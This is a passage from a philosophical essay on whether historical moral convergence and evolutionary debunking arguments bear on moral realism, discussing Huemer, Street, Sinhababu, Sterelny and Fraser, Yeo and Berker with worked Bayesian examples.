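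Whether or not that argument works, Huemer's case depends heavily on the lack of a good rival explanation. Suppose someone gives moral realism, combined with liberalism, a credence of 0.25, and thinks the trend had a probability of 0.6 if this view is true. If she agrees with Huemer that the trend would otherwise be a great coincidence, she might give it a probability of 0.05 if the view is false. The likelihood ratio is then 12, and her credence rises to 0.80. If Cofnas persuades her that self-interest and empathy gave the trend a probability of about 0.5 even if the view is false, the ratio is only 1.2, and her credence rises to 0.29.

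Cofnas concludes that convergence on liberalism doesn't in itself support either realism or anti-realism. Hopster goes further in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, arguing that the historical record fits anti-realism better than realism.

In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer (2023) argues that people in different societies shared their basic values from the beginning, and that there is therefore no convergence to explain. He still thinks societies tend to improve morally as they grow, learn, respond to social movements and try new ways of living, but he doesn't think this progress requires moral facts independent of human minds.

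The survey of 60 societies found near-universal approval of cooperative behaviour, which gives Sauer some support, though some of those societies also allowed slavery. People can agree that one should repay a favour and still disagree enormously about whom one may enslave, and much of Huemer's evidence is about that kind of disagreement. So there seems to be some convergence to explain, even if it is narrower than Huemer thinks.

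### Which moral principles survive evolution

Economists have asked more exactly which moral principles would survive if evolution rewarded only practical success. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) starts from the theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, that people's moral judgements come from five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

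In their model, people meet at random and play a game in which each has the same two options. The results determine their fitness, meaning how well they do in evolutionary terms. But people don't simply maximise fitness. They choose as if the payoffs were

P = Π + m(Π)

Π is the table of fitness payoffs, and m(Π) is what a person's moral principle adds to or subtracts from each entry. Fairness, for example, adds to outcomes in which the players do about equally well. The researchers first assume that people can see each other's principles, then later relax this assumption. A principle is evolutionarily stable if the people who hold it do at least as well on average as everyone else, even when a few people with some other principle appear. Evolutionary success depends only on Π, so feeling virtuous doesn't itself help anyone survive.

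Avataneo and colleagues prove that the five foundations are enough to produce every stable modification of the payoffs in games of this kind. The result isn't trivial, because some modifications can't come from any of the five, and those are unstable. But either of two smaller sets would also be enough, each combining one principle focused on individuals (care or fairness) with one focused on the group (loyalty, authority or sanctity).

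They also show that every game has at least two stable principles. People with different principles can therefore live together indefinitely, and survival alone doesn't single out one principle. A stable principle also doesn't always make people better off. A moral code designed to secure all the available gains in fitness with as few principles as possible would need only fairness or loyalty.

Moral overdrive is the case where moral feelings are so strong that they completely outweigh the practical payoffs. Each of the five principles can survive in this form in at least one game, but it never raises people's fitness above what they would get without it.

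The two farmers with the shared drainage ditch show how strong feelings can hurt the person who has them. Each gets 1 a year if both work and 0 if neither does, while a farmer who works alone gets −1 and the other gets 2. Suppose one farmer gets a bonus in her own mind whenever both do equally well. With a bonus of 1, she is just willing to work, but only if her neighbour is certain to. With a bonus of 100, she will work if the chance that he works is at least 50.5%. A neighbour who works just that often gets about 1.5 on average, more than the 1 that each of two reliable farmers gets. She gets almost nothing, so neighbours like him would spread at her expense.

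This result is useful for judging how strongly people should feel about fairness if they want cooperation to last. It helps little in deciding whether fairness is right, since principles that raise fitness would survive whether or not they were true. The game is also symmetric, meaning the players could swap places and face the same choices. Masters and slaves could not, so the model leaves out the kind of inequality that abolitionists were fighting.

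The model also doesn't explain Huemer's trend. Loyalty, authority and sanctity can survive as well as care and fairness, and the basic result doesn't favour liberal values. Avataneo and colleagues predict that more market-oriented societies will put more emphasis on sanctity and less on care, and they find support for this in survey data from different countries. This is somewhat at odds with Cofnas's idea that progress makes people more empathetic, although a market-oriented society isn't necessarily a rich one.

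### Judging the experiments

Historians of a victorious society are likely to say that history has vindicated its values. If the Axis powers had won the Second World War, schoolbooks might now describe the defeat of liberalism as moral progress. Huemer's list of changes would look very different, but the arguments for and against liberalism would be no better or worse than they are now.

Anderson answers by looking at how people changed their minds as well as what they ended up believing. She emphasises contention, in which people challenge the rules for how others treat them through argument, lawsuits, protest or revolution. The Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) describes contention as part of a practical kind of moral inquiry that uses experiments in living and tries to remove bias. A belief that survives years of challenge from the people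 it harms has passed a harder test than one that people in power discuss only with each other.

Even someone who doesn't believe that people are equals has a reason to ask everyone. Planters who thought slaves were inferior, but wanted to know whether they were contented, would have learned more by letting the slaves answer freely than by asking other planters. This is a reason to hear the slaves as witnesses, though it doesn't show that their interests should count equally.

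Another difficulty is that the cases aren't all independent. Huemer gives the dates on which 49 countries abolished slavery, but Britain abolished it across most of its empire with a single law and pressed other governments to end the slave trade. The timing of Britain's own movement also depended on local events. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown traces its start in the late 1780s to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. In the same period, industrialisation was giving power to people who had less to lose from abolition, and we can't test whether slavery would have ended without it.

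The hardest problem is deciding what counts as success. Planters judged emancipation by the sugar harvest, while freed people judged it by how much control they had over their own lives. If each side judges the results by the values it already holds, the results can't show that either side is wrong.

Dewey would say that people can revise these standards too. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a man who has always bought cheap, durable suits needs one for job interviews. When he considers what this suit is for, he may decide that style matters more than he had thought. Similarly, a doctor whose treatment fails may reconsider the diagnosis instead of just trying another drug. A planter who at first cares only about sugar might deal with free workers as tenants, customers and opponents in court, and find he can no longer think of them as tools.

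The planter might also not revise his standard. The man buying the suit revises his because he wants a job, and the planter needs some other concern that gives him a reason to do the same. Most people care about enough different things for this to happen fairly often. But someone whose values all agree with one another could live through emancipation, understand exactly what it did for the freed people and still regret it. Dewey's method gives people whose values conflict a way to learn from experience, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone who uses it will reach the same conclusion.

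This test is also hard to apply to those who can't contest their own treatment. A reader commenting on *Moral bias and corrective practices*, a lecture in which Anderson discusses abolition, complains that she draws very strong conclusions from one country's history. The reader adds that if only mass resistance by the oppressed could improve their treatment, there would be no hope for animals or future generations. Yet laws protect animals and children, who never organised to demand them. Anderson could reply that other people contended on their behalf, but those people had to be convinced that animals and children mattered without hearing them argue for themselves.

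## What the origins of moral beliefs say about their reliability

Huemer thinks liberal values spread because people came to see that they were true, and Cofnas thinks they would have spread even if they weren't. People can similarly ask whether they would hold a particular moral belief even if it were false. A planter who was sure that slavery was right had an obvious motive to think so. That doesn't prove he was wrong, but it makes his certainty very poor evidence that he was right.

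Sinhababu's route from facts to moral conclusions applies this idea systematically. We identify the process that produced a belief, estimate its truth ratio (the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true), and move our credence in the belief towards that ratio.

### Identifying the process

The first step is harder than it looks, because we can describe what produced a belief in many ways. In one of Sinhababu's examples, Rene sees that Elisabeth has sent him a letter. We could say that he formed this belief through eyesight, which is reliable, or through "eyesight or wishful thinking", which isn't. The second description combines two mechanisms that have nothing in common. Sinhababu proposes classifying processes by how they work, as chemists classify substances. All samples of gold have the same atomic structure, so melting a few tells us the temperature at which the rest will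 melt.

Most belief-forming processes also work better in some conditions than in others. People can recognise a frog at twenty metres in daylight but not on a moonless night. Sinhababu argues that conditions like these explain errors better than subject matter does. We can't see most bacteria because they are small, and we would expect to see one unusual species more easily because it grows to 0.75 millimetres. So if the same process produces moral and non-moral beliefs in similar conditions, its record on non-moral questions is evidence of how reliable its moral beliefs are.

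A method's success with one subject can be evidence that it works on another, even before anyone can check it there directly. Galileo's critics could have objected that people had checked his telescope on ships but not on planets. Yet in 1676 Ole Rømer used telescope observations of one of Jupiter's moons to estimate the speed of light to within 30% of the right answer, centuries before anyone could send a spacecraft to check what the telescope showed.

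This is a good reply when we know we are using the same instrument. But nobody will ever be able to check a moral belief directly, so we need strong evidence that the same process is at work.

### Judgements about large numbers

Sinhababu's example of an unreliable process is intuitive reasoning about large quantities. When psychologists ask people to mark a million on a line that runs from a thousand to a billion, many put it near the middle, though it belongs about a thousandth of the way along.

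People seem to make a similar mistake about the size of a disaster. In a study Sinhababu cites, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save seabirds from dying in oil. People offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If the same process produces both results, the feeling that the largest disaster is hardly worse than the smallest deserves little trust, and we can conclude this without deciding what a bird's life is worth.

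The two results match only loosely. Someone who puts a million halfway between a thousand and a billion still knows that 200,000 is more than 20,000, so we would expect the offers to rise at every step. People also have limited budgets, and someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds may not have $8,000 to save 200,000. Some people may just have named what seemed a decent contribution.

Even if trouble with large numbers explains the offers, we need a moral premise about how to add up harms to conclude that 200,000 deaths are a hundred times as bad as 2,000. Similarly, people who deny that an enormous population of slightly happy people could be better than a small, very happy one have a reason to trust their intuition less, but not yet a reason to accept any particular way of adding up happiness.

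### Introspection and the value of pleasure

Sinhababu's example of a reliable process is phenomenal introspection, which means noticing what your own experience is like. People are rarely wrong about whether music sounds loud to them. Some philosophers think we learn that pleasure is good in the same way. Sinhababu quotes Shelly Kagan, who thinks it is "virtually self-evident" to people who feel pleasure or pain that pleasure is good and pain is bad. If we notice that pleasure is good the way we notice that a sound is loud, our belief that pleasure is good comes from a very reliable process.

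It is doubtful that we can observe by introspection that pain is bad. When you burn your hand, you can tell by introspection how it feels and that you badly want it to stop. It is less clear that you can also observe that the feeling is bad, as something beyond your wanting it to stop.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, suggests that a pain is a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to make it stop. After taking certain drugs or having surgery, some patients say they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. So pain seems to involve both a sensation and a reaction to it, even if we usually can't tell them apart. Introspection may be a very good way to learn that we have the reaction but no guide to whether the reaction is correct.

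A hedonist can reply that the reaction is part of the pain, and that the experience as a whole is bad. This may well be true, but "I mind this" and "this is bad" are different claims. Suppose a man enjoys watching a dog suffer, and knows by introspection that he enjoys it. If his sister says there is nothing good about his enjoyment, she isn't mistaken about what his experience is like, and neither of them can settle the disagreement by introspecting more carefully.

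So introspection's record on loudness supports "I like this" much better than it supports "this is good". The second claim looks like a judgement that people add to what they observe, perhaps too quickly to notice. Sinhababu accepts that the psychology needs more evidence, and offers the example mainly to show how the method works.

### What contradictions reveal

Sinhababu also judges processes by how often they produce contradictory beliefs, as in the earlier example about eating meat. Many past societies thought genocide permissible or even obligatory, and a process that divided people evenly over it would be no more reliable than tossing a coin. We should then doubt the other beliefs it produces, even those nobody disputes. If a Christian thinks that the unreliable process that produces Hindu beliefs also produced her belief in the virgin birth, she can't keep that belief just because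 no Hindu has denied it.

Moral disagreements that are really about the facts don't count against the reliability of moral beliefs, but Sinhababu points out that a factual mistake can be an excuse for a moral one. Many men who claimed that women couldn't reason were probably trying to justify treating them as inferiors.

Contradictions are most informative when opinion is evenly divided. If a process leads 90% of people to one answer and 10% to the opposite one, its truth ratio on that question is either 0.9 or 0.1, and we can't tell which without knowing the correct answer.

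Sinhababu combines the two examples into a possible argument for hedonism. If introspection reliably shows that pleasure is good, while every other fundamental moral belief comes from emotional reactions that contradict one another wildly, then only the belief that pleasure is good would have much support.

The result depends on whether we count the emotions as one process or several. If disgust, anger and sympathy are all one process, disagreement about sex is a reason to doubt that we should rescue a drowning child. If they are three processes, disgust could be unreliable while sympathy is reliable. Sinhababu leaves this question to future psychologists. Even if the process were no more reliable than a coin flip, the belief that friendship is good in itself would still have an even chance of being true, which falls far short of showing that only pleasure is good.

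### Street's argument from evolution

Street has a much more general reason for doubt. People almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. A simple evolutionary explanation is that creatures that thought the opposite would have endangered themselves and attacked their young, and so left few descendants.

Street argues that natural selection acted on simple tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than on whole moral opinions. Chimpanzees seem to share these tendencies, which influenced the judgements people later learned to put into words. If we had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's children was sometimes called for, and the children's mothers might not hold it against them. Street admits that the details are speculative but thinks the outline is fairly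 secure.

Moral realists hold that moral truths are independent of anyone's attitudes, so they have to explain how those truths relate to what natural selection favoured. If there is no relation, forming moral beliefs was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. You would get there only by luck. Thinking carefully doesn't solve the problem, because people test each of their values against their other values, which natural selection has also influenced.

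A realist could say instead that natural selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street thinks there is a better explanation. The judgement that you should help those who help you may have worked like the reflex that pulls your hand away from a hot stove, by linking a situation to a useful response. This explains why the judgement spread, without assuming that it is true. It also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. If that tendency is a moral mistake, an ability to perceive moral truths can't explain it.

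Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts are all flawed. Others accept that natural selection didn't favor moral beliefs for being true, but think it produced roughly true ones anyway. According to Yeo, David Enoch replies that evolution tends to produce beliefs that help people survive, and survival is usually good, so those beliefs will tend to be correct. The obvious worry is that natural selection would have made us think survival was good even if it weren't. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false, so the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts they already had.

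Street herself concludes that realism is false, not that our moral beliefs are. Evolution helped to supply the attitudes people reflect on, so if moral truth depends on what they would endorse after reflection, it is no coincidence that many of those attitudes are correct.

### Beliefs that track cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, also think that evolution shaped moral thinking, but they take moral truths to be rules that belong to a good set of rules for living together. Such a set would produce gains from cooperation and share them fairly enough that almost everyone has a reason to keep cooperating. Whether a rule belongs to such a set doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. Ostrom's findings about how villages manage to share pastures are examples of the relevant facts.

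On this view, grasping a moral truth could have helped our ancestors, because people choose partners who seem trustworthy, and often the most reliable way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Groups with better rules also tended to do better.

Sterelny and Fraser think moral beliefs are more like ancient astronomy than like seventeenth-century beliefs about witches, though with a lot of error mixed in. People around the Mediterranean in AD 200 thought that the sun went round the earth, but they could still navigate and keep a calendar. If the stars had moved differently, they would have noticed and changed what they did. Burning witches, by contrast, didn't save the crops, and it would have worked no worse if the victims had been accused of something other than a bargain with the devil.

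People can hold mistaken moral beliefs because they benefit from agreeing with their neighbours, even when the neighbours are wrong. In a village where everyone thinks it is wrong for men to talk to women, a man who disagrees will seem strange and unpredictable. Powerful people can also bend moral rules in their own favour. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that moral thinking may have tracked the facts better among small bands of foragers, who lived roughly as equals, than in the first states.

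Unlike Street's argument, looking at how particular moral beliefs arose gives us a way to tell which ones deserve more trust. We have more reason to trust a rule if people adopted it after seeing how life went for neighbours with different rules, and less if people would be punished for questioning it or if it mainly benefits those who teach it.

But the whole account depends on its definition of moral truth. Sterelny and Fraser think that if people had been able to cooperate only by supporting cruel punishments, they would have approved of cruelty. On their view, this approval might even have been correct. Many people would say that it would have been a widespread and useful mistake. (There is also the earlier problem of hens, which can't offer anyone a fair bargain.)

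The same finding about the origin of a moral belief can raise or lower confidence in that belief. This could happen, for example, if biologists established that people believe in returning favours because this belief helped their ancestors cooperate.

| What moral truth is | Effect on confidence that we should return favours |
|---|---|
| Independent of our attitudes, with no connection to survival or cooperation | Lowers it |
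| Facts about what sustains fair cooperation | Raises it |
| What people would endorse after reflection | Little effect, if the belief survives reflection |

We can't tell from the biologists' discovery which row is correct. Someone who is unsure has to divide her credence among the rows, and if she gives similar weight to the first two, their effects may largely cancel out.

### How far to lower a credence

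Yeo uses Bayes' rule to work out how much a debunking argument should change someone's mind. Suppose a mother strongly feels that she owes more to her own children than to strangers, and takes this feeling as evidence that she does. Before counting the feeling, she gives the claim a credence of 0.5. She thinks the probability of having the feeling is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, so her credence rises to 0.9 before she learns where the feeling came from.

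| What she learns | Probability of the feeling if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| She could easily have lacked the feeling even if the claim were true | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| She could easily have had the feeling even if the claim were false | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The change in the third row weakens the evidence more than the change in the second. Yeo proves that this holds generally for small changes of equal size, as long as the feeling was some evidence for the claim to begin with. So learning that you would have believed something anyway weakens your evidence for it more than learning that you might easily have missed it.

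On Yeo's analysis, a debunking argument shows only that someone should lower her credence in a moral claim by some amount, and in two of these three cases she should still think the claim is more likely true than false. If the feeling turns out not to be evidence either way, she should return to the credence she had without it. She should go lower only if the feeling is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. Many debunkers go further and conclude that we should suspend judgement about our moral beliefs, or that those beliefs are probably false.

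The argument also affects only people who relied on the feeling as evidence. Someone who trusted her feelings too little might even find that she should trust them more. If psychologists already know how often a mental process goes wrong, learning why it evolved is no further reason for doubt, because the error rate already accounts for the flaw. Similarly, a doctor who knows how inaccurate a thermometer is doesn't need to know what went wrong at the factory.

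Yeo picked 0.5 for convenience, and says that evidence about how the feeling arises should determine the number in a real case. Such evidence could matter a great deal to the official choosing between cash and clubs. Suppose her credence of 0.35 in the autonomy view depends partly on a strong feeling that nobody should run other people's lives. She thought she was three times as likely to have this feeling if the view is true as if it is false, and without the feeling her credence would have been 0.15. She then learns that almost everyone who grew up in her town has the same feeling, and decides that she would have had it whether or not the view was true.

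If her credence in the autonomy view drops to 0.15 and the other two views keep their relative shares, the hedonist view rises to 0.52 and the relationship-centred view to 0.33. With her original scores, clubs now beat cash 5.5 to 5.0, so she should change her decision.

But she should first investigate the other two views in the same way. She may have learned to prize close relationships from her grandmother just as uncritically. A debunking argument can move credence from one theory to another only if it weakens the case for one more than for the other. Street's argument may be too general to help her choose, since natural selection can explain why people value pleasure, control over their lives and close relationships.

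### Berker's objection

Some philosophers claim that brain research discredits deontological intuitions, such as the intuition that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five people, but not the consequentialist intuition that it is better to save more lives. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) objects that such arguments either "rely on a shoddy inference" (quoted in Sinhababu) or appeal to moral intuitions that make the brain research irrelevant.

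Suppose scans show that people refuse to push the man because the thought of physical contact alarms them. It would not follow that their refusal is wrong because it is emotional, since people are right to be alarmed by many things. A better argument adds that physical contact makes no moral difference. But this is a moral premise, and someone who accepts it already has a reason to reject any objection to pushing that is based on contact, whatever the scans show. She might still learn from the scans that she had been reacting to contact, but they would not support the premise itself.

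Sinhababu answers that we can test a process without any premise about what matters morally. We can learn that people misjudge large numbers by watching them mark where those numbers fall on a line, and we can see that two beliefs contradict each other without knowing which is true. This meets the objection that every such argument relies on a hidden moral premise. The strength of the inference then depends on the evidence that the same process produces both kinds of belief.

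That evidence is reasonably promising for judgments about large numbers, but it is hard to see what would count as such evidence in the case of the man on the bridge. A researcher would have to show that alarm at physical contact also produces nonmoral beliefs, and that those beliefs are often false. If it produces only moral verdicts, we can only check whether they contradict each other. About 70% of people give the same pair of verdicts on the two trolley cases described earlier. If a single process produces everyone's verdicts, it is right either about 70% of the time or at most 30%, and we can't tell which from a brain scan.
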